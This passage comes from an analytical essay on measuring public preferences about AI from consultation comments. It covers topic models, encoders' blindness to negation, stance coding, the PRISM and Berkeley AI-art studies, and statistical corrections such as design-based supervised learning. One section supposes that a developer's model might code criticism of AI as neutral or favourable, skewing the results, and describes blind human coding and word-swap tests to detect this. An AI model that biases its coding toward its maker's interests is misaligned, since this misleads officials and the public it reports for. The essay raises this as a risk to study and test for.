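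Summaries can also hide disagreement. ISED used the same method to summarize 32 reports from its expert task force, and it published the reports, so readers can compare them with the summary. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, argues that the summary presents trust and safety as a settled goal, while the experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to move quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarize the reports, so this comparison could contain similar errors. But BetaKit reported that Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who looked through some of the reports, also wrote on LinkedIn that the experts' diagnosis was consistent "but the prescriptions are not".

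It isn't clear whether the language models or the officials who edited the summary removed the disagreement. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, a Reboot Democracy essay by Beth Simone Noveck, argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to what was said and contest how it represents them. Quotations help with tracing, but even a quotation for every theme won't reveal one the summary omits.

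### When an AI model codes opinions about AI

The company that makes the language model often has a stake in the result of a consultation about AI, which it usually doesn't in one about water or transport. ISED used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort opinions on how Canada should regulate and support the AI industry. Anthropic used Claude to classify 80,508 interviews about what people want from AI, and the Chinese study used a model from DeepSeek to judge whether posts were for or against generative AI.

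Developers train their models in how to talk about AI, and this training might affect how a model interprets an ambiguous complaint. For example, the model might code "I don't want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend" as a suggestion for improving chatbots when the writer meant it as an objection to them. Such bias could occur without a company intending it, though this possibility doesn't prove that the results are biased.

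Overall accuracy can conceal a bias of this kind. Suppose 60 of 100 comments favour AI and 40 oppose it. A model codes 95% of the favourable comments and 75% of the critical ones correctly, and marks the rest as neutral. It codes 87 of the 100 comments correctly, but its totals are 57 in favour and 30 against, so the lead for AI grows from 20 points to 27. Running the model again would give much the same result. Using several companies' models and taking a majority vote, as CAT does with its models, would help only if those models didn't share the bias.

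Analysts can test for this by having people code a sample without seeing the model's codes, then comparing the model's error rates for favourable and critical comments. They can also replace "AI" with another technology in comments that still make sense after the change. If a model codes "I don't trust AI companies with my data" as neutral but "I don't trust phone companies with my data" as negative, it is treating criticism of AI differently.

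Using AI to analyse responses might also affect who takes part in a consultation. The Department for Transport found in 2023 that people were generally comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, but it also cites a national survey in which only 30% said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. People who distrust AI may see little point in explaining why to an AI model. If they don't respond, the consultation will underestimate opposition to AI, however accurately the model codes the responses.

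## Why a topic is not a preference

A topic shows what people wrote about, while a preference concerns what they want done about it. Even if software sorted every comment about AI correctly, a list of topics would leave out much of what a designer or minister needs to know. The sample comment, "I don't want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend, but it should be polite", would probably share a topic about chatbots as friends with all of these invented comments:

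| What differs | Comment |
|---|---|
| Stance | "I want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend, and it should be polite." |
| Strength | "Chatbots that pretend to be my friend are slightly annoying." |
| Conditions | "A chatbot shouldn't pretend to be my friend unless I ask it to." |
| Trade-offs | "I'd let a chatbot pretend to be my friend if it made fewer mistakes." |
| Meaning of a word | "A chatbot should be a real friend and tell me when I'm wrong." |

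If every one of these writers changed their mind overnight, the topic's share would stay the same.

### Why opposite comments land together

Cleaning the text for LDA often removes "don't", which makes the first comment in the table look the same as the sample comment. An encoder does receive "don't", but the word may have little effect on the embedding.

Cao (2025) illustrates this in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* by comparing the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". In eight of nine encoders, the negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth they were equally close.

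In a larger test, Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Eight recent encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence about 23% of the time when people considered the pair nearly equivalent, and 52% of the time when they considered it only roughly equivalent. The problem may be worse in long comments, where "not" is one word among many. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Adding "very well" produced a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

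These tests are harsh, because people who disagree rarely write the same sentence with and without "not". Opponents of AI companions may write about loneliness and manipulation while supporters write about comfort, and an encoder could separate them by vocabulary. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three encoders on full arguments for and against various claims, with instructions specifying which side to retrieve, such as statements rejecting a claim. With the best encoder, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but on the wrong side. An encoder that ignored stance would score about 50% if each side had the same number of arguments. Analysts who cluster comments don't usually give the encoder a stance instruction, so they can't count on even this much separation.

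Further training can make encoders more sensitive to stance. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, trained encoders on arguments for and against controversial claims. Similar training by Sparacino and colleagues cut the best encoder's error rate from 39.7% to 2%. But on another set of arguments, the share of cases with the right stance but the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse, and more varied training data reduced it in sufficiently powerful models. In a clustering of comments, topical collapse could put objections to AI friends in the same group as objections to data centres.

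Cao's method avoids this by leaving the encoder unchanged and giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that respond to negation. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on a difficult three-choice test rose from 59% to 74%. Cao recommends using the reweighted embeddings only for tasks that depend on negation and the original ones for finding topics. An analyst could therefore group comments by topic with the original embeddings, then use the reweighted ones to separate the two sides within each topic.

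### What 1,500 people asked for

The clearest evidence of what topics hide comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents imagined instructing an AI model how to behave and described, in their own words, the traits it should consistently show and the behaviour they didn't want to see. Their answers averaged 40 words.

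One researcher coded all the answers by hand, using an existing list of human values with some additions. They scored each value 1 if the person asked for it, 0 if the person's view was mixed or unclear, and −1 if the person asked for the opposite. The sample comment could score 1 for politeness and −1 for human-likeness. The table shows a few of the results.

| Value | Requested | Mixed or unclear | Rejected |
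|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Privacy | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Influencing users, including through bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

A method that counts mentions would at best recover the row totals. It would rank influence as the seventh most common value, with 282 mentions, although 94% of them came from people who didn't want it. It would count 229 mentions of human-likeness, from 15% of respondents, without showing that a third of them were rejections. Some people wanted an AI that could "provide emotional support when needed", while others said it should "maintain a distance" or worried that it would replace human relationships.

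Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measure this kind of division with a controversy score, which is the smaller of the two sides divided by all mentions:

$$\text{controversy}=\frac{\min(n^+,n^-)}{n}$$

Here $n^+$ is the number of requests, $n^-$ the number of rejections and $n$ the number of mentions. The score is 0.33 for human-likeness and 0.04 for influence, out of a maximum of 0.5. Any report that codes stance could add this score with almost no extra work.

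Truthfulness has a controversy score of zero, and 49% of respondents requested it, far more than any other value. But those who explained what they meant gave different and sometimes conflicting definitions. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Still others wanted facts even if unpopular, including one who wrote "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". If a user asks about a fringe medical theory, an AI that defers to expert consensus will satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

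The study doesn't establish how common each definition is. Most people who asked for truthfulness used only words such as "factual" or "accurate", and the researchers give no counts for the rest. The answers show that the definitions conflict, but not that a large share of the 49% would disagree in practice.

People also attached conditions to their requests. One person wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others distinguished between what it should do by default and what it could do on request. Neither a topic about human-like AI nor a count of people for and against it would capture that condition. But the survey question invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so the answers can't show how often people would add such conditions unprompted.

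What people ask for can also differ from what they choose. The researchers checked 50 of PRISM participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 responses containing factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. In two cases, the participant preferred the option with the most errors, most likely because they didn't notice the mistakes.

The coding was only moderately reliable. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the average kappa between the two coders was 0.49. They disagreed mainly about broad values, such as customization and the codebook's combined category "Helpful, Friendship & Love", so the figure of 23% who requested that category is less certain than it looks. A language model given the same codebook had a kappa of 0.55 with the human codes on that sample and 0.51 on the full dataset. The model assigned values more freely than the first coder,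 but the two shared nine of their ten most common values. The first coder had seen the model's codes before doing the full coding, which could have raised their agreement.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale originally hoped that a language model could build the codebook by itself. They showed it the answers one after another and gave it tools to keep its own list of codes. The early codes were useful, but as the number of answers grew, the codes became too broad or repeated one another, and the model rarely corrected them. Tools that find themes in batches and merge them afterwards, such as the Department for Transport's, may avoid this problem. But an automatic codebook whose codes become too broad would lose the distinctions between different people's ideas of truthfulness.

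### Artists' opinions on a map of public debate

In their AI-art study, *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Ariya Mukherjee-Gandhi and Oliver Muellerklein of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the topics of a public debate preserve the opinions of the people the debate affects. The July 2026 version uses 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents that the researchers found through Google. They split the documents into 1,736 passages, embedded the passages with the e5-large-v2 encoder, and sorted them into 20 topics with UMAP and k-means.

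They then took the answers of 252 artists working in the United States from an earlier survey by Lovato and colleagues. The artists had been asked whether AI threatens art workers, whether it is a positive development for art, who should own AI art in an artist's style, whether developers should disclose their training data, and what compensation would be fair. The researchers turned each answer into a short statement, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". They then recorded which of the 20 topics each of the 1,259 statements was assigned to.

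| Subject | Where the statements landed |
|---|---|
| Ownership | All 24 positions in "AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity" |
| Positive development | 116 agreed, 69 disagreed and 67 were unsure, all in the same topic as ownership |
| Threat | 152 agreed and 44 were unsure, in "AI as Creative Collaborator"; 55 disagreed, in the authenticity topic |
| Disclosure | 204 agreed, in the collaborator topic; 48 disagreed or were unsure, in the authenticity topic |
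| Compensation | 37 positions across five topics |

Someone who looked only at topics could not tell artists who welcome AI from those who don't, or artists who claim ownership of AI art in their style from those who reject the idea. The labels can also mislead readers, since the topic "AI as Creative Collaborator" contained every artist who called AI a threat.

The templates may have caused the result. All 116 artists who considered AI art models a positive development gave the same answer, so the template turned their answers into the same sentence. The 1,259 statements represent only 70 distinct positions, and the finding about positive development depends on three of them. Those three sentences share most of their words, so an encoder is unlikely to place them far apart. In Cao's test, this encoder placed a paraphrase closer than a negation to the original sentence 77% of the time, but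 the negations were still very close to the originals. The study's significance tests don't rule this out either, because they count every artist's statement separately and compare the result with statements scattered evenly over the topics.

The templates did separate opposite opinions in statements about threat and disclosure, although unsure artists were grouped with those who agreed in one case and with those who disagreed in the other. Opposite opinions therefore don't always end up together, but an analyst can't predict from the subject when they will.

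Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein made two checks that bear on the objection. The first tested whether the artists' statements fell into unusual topics only because they were short. They extracted 750 short sentences on the same five subjects from the public documents and compared their distribution across the topics with that of the artists' statements. They measured the difference with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that are as different as possible. It was 0.734 for the short sentences and 0.740 for the full passages, so shortness alone doesn't explain where the artists' statements fell. But because this check compares artists with the public, it doesn't show whether artists who disagree with one another would still fall into the same topics if they used their own words.

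The second check comes closer. The researchers took 38 answers that artists had written freely, and 84% landed in the same topic region as the corresponding template. But all 38 were about compensation, where the templates were already the most spread out. The researchers did not check the two most striking results, on ownership and positive development, against freely written answers. A better test would be to ask artists to explain in their own words whether AI is good for art, and see whether supporters and critics still end up in the same topic.

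The study attributes the merger to how public debate treats artists, but the encoder and the templates could explain much of it. Either explanation is a problem for measuring preferences. People often reuse a consultation question's wording in their answers, so embedding those answers could produce the same merger.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers rebuilt the analysis for the July 2026 version of the study and replaced nearly all the earlier figures, even though they used the same survey and almost the same documents.

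| | Earlier version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and passages | 131 and 891 | 125 and 1,736 |
| Clustering | HDBSCAN, 22 topics | K-means, 20 topics |
| Topics without any artists' statements | 14 | 15 |
| Topic containing all ownership positions | Artist backlash and ethical gatekeeping | AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity |
| Main topics for statements on positive development | Pop-culture debate about AI; AI as artistic collaborator | AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity |
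| Share of public debate about institutions and markets | 35.6% | 4.9% |
| Share about the philosophy of creativity | 7.5% | 38.1% |

In both versions, artists' statements were concentrated in a few topics and all the ownership positions shared one topic, so those results are fairly robust. The finding that every opinion on positive development falls in one topic is not, because the earlier version split these statements between two. The shares of public debate changed even more. The earlier version suggests that the debate was mostly about museums, markets and money, while the later one suggests that it was mostly philosophical. The check with short sentences also changed direction, bringing artists and the public closer together on the earlier map but moving them further apart on the later one. Oddly, the map's stability scores, 0.56 and 0.71, are the same in both versions.

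### Attention and preference

Topic shares are better suited to measuring salience, which is how readily or how often people bring up a subject, than to measuring preferences. Political scientists know this difference from a long-running survey question that asks people to name the country's most important problem. Someone who answers "immigration" may want more of it or less. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005 that the answers also mix how important an issue is with how much of a problem it currently is. For example, few people name clean water while their taps work, even if they consider it important.

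The same applies to comments about AI. Only 2% of the PRISM respondents requested privacy, but the other 98% may still want it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may not mention features they take for granted. Yet 22% requested politeness, which surprised the researchers because most AI models are already polite. The number of people who request a feature therefore may not show how strongly people want it or whether current models lack it.

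The share of people who mention a subject depends on how many care about it and how many of them mention it. Suppose 80% of people want privacy but only 5% of them mention it, while 20% want a chatbot with a sense of humour and 40% of them mention it. Privacy will appear in 4% of comments and humour in 8%. If news of a data leak then leads 25% of the people who want privacy to say so, privacy will appear in 20% of comments, although nobody's preferences have changed.

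News events affect which AI topics people discuss. In the Berkeley study, a few events, such as the 2018 auction of an AI-generated portrait at Christie's and the release of the image generator DALL-E, drove which topics were prominent. Rising attention to AI art after an auction is weak evidence that artists' demands have changed. The wording of a survey question also affects what comes to respondents' minds. PRISM asked about "personality traits", which may have encouraged people to write about friendliness.

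Salience is still worth knowing. If a survey asked people whether they want an AI to be truthful, private, polite and safe, most would probably say yes to everything, and we would learn little about their priorities. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that spontaneous answers can reveal underlying attitudes because they show what people consider most important without a list to prompt them. Nearly half the respondents brought up truthfulness unprompted, which is good evidence that it matters to them. Salience can also help a company or government decide what to investigate first, since people are more likely to complain about things that are on their minds. It is a much poorer guide to what to do about those things, especially when people disagree as much as they do about human-likeness.

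### What stance detection repairs

Stance detection identifies a writer's position on a subject, which a topic alone does not show. *Op-Fed* (2025), a study of discussions at the US central bank, distinguishes two versions of the task. The more common version classifies a text as for, against or neutral towards a subject, such as gun control. The other compares the text with a full statement, such as "We should disband NATO", and records whether the writer agrees, disagrees, only discusses it or writes about something else.

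The second version suits requests better. The sample comment is hard to classify if the target is "chatbots", but its writer disagrees with "Chatbots should act like friends" and agrees with "Chatbots should be polite". The analyst has to choose these statements, and a poor choice can force complex opinions into the wrong category. In the Berkeley study, 55 of the 252 artists agreed both that AI art models threaten art workers and that the models are a positive development for art, so a single code for or against AI art would misrepresent all 55.

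Sentiment analysis doesn't measure preferences either, because it measures whether a text's tone is positive or negative. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) gave a language model worked examples to show that an argument's overall sentiment needn't match its stance on a particular concept. One PRISM respondent wrote, "I don't want to see those cold and robotic responses". The tone is negative, but the writer is asking for a more human-like AI.

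With accurate stance codes, a report could replace "15% of people mentioned human-likeness" with "131 people wanted it, 76 didn't and 22 had mixed or unclear views". Language models make stance coding practical, although they tend to code stance less accurately than topic. The codes would also have shown that 265 people rejected AI influence.

But stance codes can't distinguish people's views on truthfulness, because all 729 people were in favour of it and disagreed about what it meant. They also give the same −1 to someone who finds human-like AI "very creepy" and to someone who would merely prefer it to be less friendly. The codes also leave out trade-offs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which making a model warmer also made it less accurate. A person who asks for a warm and truthful AI gets a 1 for each, and the codes don't show which the person would give up.

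With a more detailed codebook, coders can record the conditions a writer sets and the reasons they give in separate fields. This recovers some of the missing information, but not what the writer left out, and most people who asked for truthfulness never said what they meant by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore recommend asking people directly about particular values and telling them about the trade-offs. The writer of the sample comment could then explain whether asking how the user's day went counts as being polite or as pretending to be a friend.

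## Estimating shares and group differences from imperfect labels

Software will mislabel some comments even when the codebook records what people want. These mistakes affect the estimated share of comments that make a request and any comparison of that share between groups, such as artists and programmers. Political scientists have developed ways to correct these estimates without correcting every label.

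### Four principles for automated text analysis

Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, wrote a guide for political scientists that set out four principles:

1. Every quantitative model of language is wrong, but some are useful. Nobody knows exactly how people produce a text, so analysts should judge a model by how well it does a particular job, not by how realistic it is.
2. Software adds to what human readers can do but doesn't replace them. People still have to choose the categories, read documents and interpret the results.
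3. No method is best for every task, because corpora and research questions differ. The neural model that helped people write labels for congressional bills, for example, was not the one that best matched readers' rankings of documents.
4. Analysts must validate the results every time. A method's success on one corpus is weak evidence that it will work on the next.

Validation usually reveals labeling errors that the analyst has to address. Switching to a more accurate classifier reduces these errors but can still make the estimated share of comments in a category less accurate.

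### Why an accurate classifier can give the wrong share

Suppose 20 of 100 comments ask for privacy. One classifier misses 10 of them and wrongly tags 10 others, so it labels 80 comments correctly and estimates the share at 20%. A second classifier also misses 10 but wrongly tags none, so it labels 90 comments correctly and estimates the share at 10%. The first classifier gets the share right because its two kinds of error cancel out. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) warn in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that the bias in estimated shares can grow even as the percentage of correctly classified documents rises.

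Two error rates determine the share a classifier reports. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the proportion of relevant comments that it tags, and specificity, $Sp$, is the proportion of irrelevant comments that it leaves untagged. If the true share is $p$, the observed share is

$$q=Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$$

The first term counts correct tags and the second counts false ones. Solving for the true share gives

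$$p=\frac{q-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose a classifier looks for comments about losing work to AI, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. It tags 14% of artists' comments and 20% of programmers' comments. The true shares are (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 7% for artists and (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 17% for programmers. Programmers therefore raise the subject 2.5 times as often as artists, although the classifier tags their comments only 1.4 times as often. The classifier labels 89% of the artists' comments correctly, but two thirds of the ones it tags are false positives, because so few artists' comments are about losing work.

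When both groups have the same error rates, the observed difference is smaller than the true one but points in the same direction. If the error rates differ, the observed difference can be larger than the true one or point the other way. For example, programmers also use "job" for a task that a computer runs, which could cause more false tags in their comments. If specificity were 0.84 for programmers, their true share would be (0.20 − 0.16) / 0.54 = 7%, the same as for artists after rounding. If it were 0.82, their share would be 4%, and artists would be the more worried group. An analyst who compares groups should therefore measure the error rates in each one.

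Measuring sensitivity and specificity precisely takes a lot of hand-coding. A random sample of 200 artists' comments would contain only about 13 about losing work, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity. Small errors in specificity also matter for rare subjects. If the true specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the share of artists' comments about losing work would be 10% instead of 7%.

### Estimating a share without sorting the comments

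Social scientists often need only the proportion of documents in each category, not a label for each document. *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) proposed estimating the proportions directly.

Suppose people hand-code some comments and find that the word "friend" appears in 60% of those about AI companions and 10% of the others. In the full corpus, it appears in 25% of comments. If $p$ is the share about companions, then 0.25 = 0.6$p$ + 0.1(1 − $p$), which gives $p$ = 30%. This is the earlier equation with a single word as the classifier. The word is too unreliable for sorting individual comments, but its errors don't bias the estimated share as long as the analyst knows how often they occur.

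The full method uses many words and can handle more than two categories. For a small random set of words, it records which combination each document contains. The frequency of a combination $S$ in the corpus must satisfy

$$P(S)=\sum_j P(S\mid D=j)\,P(D=j)$$

where $P(S\mid D=j)$ is the combination's frequency among hand-coded documents in category $j$, and $P(D=j)$ is the unknown share of that category. Each combination supplies an equation, and the program finds the shares that fit all the equations best. It then repeats the calculation with other sets of words and averages the results.

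The hand-coded comments don't need the same mix of categories as the corpus, but people writing about a category must use the same words in both. Suppose an analyst reuses last year's hand-coded comments after a company launches a chatbot called Friend. If the word "friend" appears in 35% of all comments because people are discussing the product, the estimated share of comments about companions rises from 30% to 50%, even if the true share hasn't changed.

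The method also works poorly when comments in different categories use similar language, which is a serious problem for measuring stance. If "friend" appears in 60% of comments by supporters of AI companions and 58% of those by opponents, an error of one percentage point in the word's overall frequency changes estimated support by 50 percentage points. Jerzak and colleagues addressed both weaknesses by using continuous text features instead of the presence or absence of words, and by matching hand-coded documents to similar ones in the corpus. Their version performed substantially better across 73 datasets.

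### When the same comments supply the categories and the result

These corrections require fixed categories, but a topic model finds its categories in the comments. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, explain why it can be misleading to discover categories and estimate effects with the same texts. They use an imaginary experiment in which two of four people, chosen at random, receive some treatment, such as a message to read, and all four then write about politics:

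| | Subject if treated | Subject if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

If persons 1 and 2 are randomly assigned to treatment, the researcher finds two categories, morals and immigration. If persons 3 and 4 are assigned instead, the categories are polarization and taxes. Any other assignment produces all four. The random assignment therefore determines which effects the researcher can estimate, and another run of the experiment might measure something else. The researcher can't assess whether such an estimate is biased, because there is no fixed quantity to compare it with.

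Another danger is overfitting, or mistaking a chance pattern in one set of texts for a general one. Suppose an analyst compares artists and programmers on 50 topics, and the groups don't differ on any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst should still expect two or three false differences. The problem gets worse if the analyst adjusts the number of topics or their labels until an interesting difference appears, which an honest analyst can do without noticing.

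The remedy is to discover the categories in one part of the data and estimate the effects in another:

1. Divide the documents at random, by default into halves, and set one half aside before even cleaning the text.
2. Use the other half to find categories, name them and check them, with as many attempts as necessary.
3. Fix the categories, their labels and the rules for assigning documents to them.
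4. Apply them once to the reserved half and estimate the effects.
5. Check whether the labels fit the reserved documents, without changing anything.

Egami and colleagues had to repeat an experiment to follow this last rule. They asked 1,299 people how the US government should treat a man convicted of entering the country illegally. Some respondents read that he had earlier served prison sentences, one of them for a violent crime, and others read that he had never been in prison. The researchers used a structural topic model to find topics in half of the answers, but some of their labels turned out to be inaccurate for the other half. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 people. This time, two researchers labelled the topics independently before agreeing on the final labels. In the reserved half, respondents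 who had read about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment.

A government can't easily repeat a consultation when its labels fail. Splitting the data also makes rare requests harder to find. If six people ask for polite chatbots, only about three will be in the half used for discovery. With a large corpus, a smaller part may be enough for discovery. In a study of 113,424 consumer complaints about financial companies, Egami and colleagues used 10% for discovery and the rest for estimation.

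The same author may write several comments, and campaigns send copies of form letters. If copies of a letter are in both halves, its topic will reappear in the reserved half even if nobody else raised it. Analysts should therefore keep each author's comments, and all copies of a letter, in the same half.

### Correcting machine labels with a random sample

Once the categories are fixed, software can label every comment and people can code a random sample to correct the total. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning (DSL). It replaces each comment's label with

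$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g(Q_i,X_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i-\hat g(Q_i,X_i)\bigr)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the machine's label for comment $i$, and $X_i$ contains other information, such as the author's occupation. The function $\hat g$ predicts the human label, $Y_i$, from both. $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the comment and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the comment's probability of selection for human coding. The average of $\tilde Y_i$ estimates the share, and a regression on $\tilde Y_i$ estimates differences between groups.

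Suppose there are 10,000 comments by programmers, and the classifier from the earlier example tags 2,000 of them as being about losing work. People code a random 300, so $\pi_i$ is 0.03 for every comment. In the simplest version, $\hat g$ is just the machine's label:

| Who tagged the comment | Comments in the sample | $\tilde Y_i$ for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 35 | 1 |
| Only the human coder | 15 | 0 + 1/0.03 = 33.3 |
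| Only the classifier | 25 | 1 − 1/0.03 = −32.3 |
| Neither | 225 | 0 |

The other 9,700 comments keep their machine labels, which include 1,940 tags. The values of $\tilde Y_i$ add up to 1,667, so the corrected share is 16.7% instead of 20%. A value of −32.3 means nothing for a single comment, so the analyst can't use DSL to identify which comments are about losing work. But each error in the sample stands for about 33 errors in the corpus, so the average is right apart from chance variation in the sample, however bad the classifier is.

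The 300 human labels alone would also give 16.7%, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Adding the machine labels can narrow that margin, but with the simplest $\hat g$ it hardly changes. A better $\hat g$ accounts for how often the classifier is right. In the sample, 58% of tagged comments and 6% of untagged ones are really about losing work. Using these figures as the predictions reduces the margin to 3.5 points, about what 440 human labels alone would give. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, combining its labels with the same 300 human labels would be about as precise as using 1,100 human labels alone. The classifier's quality therefore affects the estimate's precision but not its validity. To avoid overfitting, DSL divides the human-coded comments into parts and predicts each part with a $\hat g$ fitted on the others.

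DSL requires the analyst to know each comment's chance of being selected for human coding, and no chance can be zero. Many analysts check only the comments the software has tagged. In the example, this would reveal the 25 false tags but none of the 15 missed comments. The chances can vary between comments. In a related method, confidence-driven inference, people are more likely to code the comments that a model labels with low confidence, and the calculation accounts for these different chances, as Baumann and colleagues explain. The human coders should work without seeing the machine's labels, as they did in the blind test of CAT.

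The machine label can be a code from a language model, a topic share from LDA or membership in an embedding cluster, so DSL can fix some problems with topic models. A random sample includes comments that HDBSCAN left as outliers, so the correction adds back those that belong to the category. If two random seeds give different shares for jobs, correcting both with the same codebook and human labels should bring the two estimates close together. But the analyst needs a written definition of the category, because human coders can't apply a list of words consistently.

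### How many human labels are enough

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals computed from labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested DSL on real texts that people had already coded, using about 500 texts and 100 human labels per task. The table shows three tasks. Typical error is the root mean squared error in the estimated share, in percentage points, and coverage is how often the 95% interval contained the true share.

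| | Misinformation | Emotion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 78% | 70% | 57% |
| Typical error, model's labels alone | 9.2 | 2.9 | 34.9 |
| Typical error, human labels alone | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Typical error, DSL | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Coverage, model's labels alone | 1% | 67% | 0% |
| Coverage, DSL | 96% | 94% | 95% |

The uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error for emotion, where the model's mistakes largely cancelled out, but an analyst couldn't have known this without human labels. Their error was much larger for misinformation, even though the model was more accurate there.

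One hundred labels were therefore enough for a valid confidence interval, but the interval was wide. A typical error of 4.3 points means a margin of more than eight points either way, which is too wide to tell apart the shares of most topics in a report on AI. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many labels. In the example of artists and programmers, 300 human labels in each group would give an estimated difference of 10 points, with a margin of about 4.

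More complicated analyses need more labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference, another method that uses a human-coded sample to correct an estimate from machine labels. In regressions with four explanatory variables on four datasets, the methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. On average, both were more accurate than human labels alone, and DSL was usually the better of the two. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Analysts should therefore also calculate the result from the human labels alone and investigate any difference much larger than chance would suggest.

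Corrected estimates also have wider confidence intervals than uncorrected ones, so they miss more real differences. Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested DSL and confidence-driven inference. For a public report, a missed difference may be less harmful than a false headline about what artists or programmers want.

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) similarly argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers who use a language model to measure something in text must combine its output with a human-labeled validation sample before drawing statistical conclusions. Outside social science, *LUCID* (2026) uses DSL to correct a language model's ratings of individual reasoning steps.

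### When the human labels are wrong too

DSL treats the human labels as correct, although human coders often disagree. Having an expert settle every disputed case is expensive. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL so that an expert needs to review only some of the human-coded documents.

Suppose software labels 10,000 comments, two people code a random 1,000, and an expert decides on the right label for a random 250 of those. The method first uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the software's:

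$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(\hat\mu_i-\hat g_i)+\frac{R_iV_i}{\pi_i\rho_i}(A_i-\hat\mu_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction from the software's label, and $\hat\mu_i$ is a prediction that also uses the two coders' labels. $A_i$ is the expert's decision, $V_i$ is 1 if the expert reviewed the comment, and $\rho_i$ is the chance that the expert reviews a comment that people have coded. In this example, $\pi_i$ is 0.1 and $\rho_i$ is 0.25, so each correction by the expert counts 1/(0.1 × 0.25) = 40 times.

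Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. When the coders' labels contained useful information, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than that of DSL using only the expert's labels. The expert can focus on comments the coders disagreed about but must also review some they agreed on, because both coders can make the same mistake.

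The "true" label in this method is the one expert review would produce. If the experts misunderstand what commenters mean by a chatbot being a "friend", the correction will move the estimated share towards the share their mistaken labels would give.

### What the corrections cannot repair

All these methods estimate what careful readers would find in the corpus, so they don't remove selection bias, and neither would coding every comment by hand. The human-coded sample can also go out of date if a forum keeps growing, because it includes none of the newer comments. The analyst then has to assume that the software makes the same errors on those comments as on the older ones.

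A correction also can't fix a codebook that has the wrong categories. If the code is "mentions human-like AI", DSL can estimate how many comments mention it, but not how many of those object to it.

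## How results from text compare with representative surveys

Even with every label corrected, a topic model describes only the comments in its corpus. Checking whether those comments resemble the views of the public requires a survey of the public. Anthropic came close to making this comparison at the end of 2025, when it interviewed its users about AI and surveyed Americans on the same subject within a few weeks of each other.

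### Two studies for one company

The interviews took place during one week in December. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude that asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. The results cover 80,508 people in 159 countries. *Compacting*, an essay that quotes the study's appendix, reports that 112,846 people took part and that Anthropic discarded about 32,000 interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Some of the minimal answers may have come from people with little to say about AI, whose views a survey would count.

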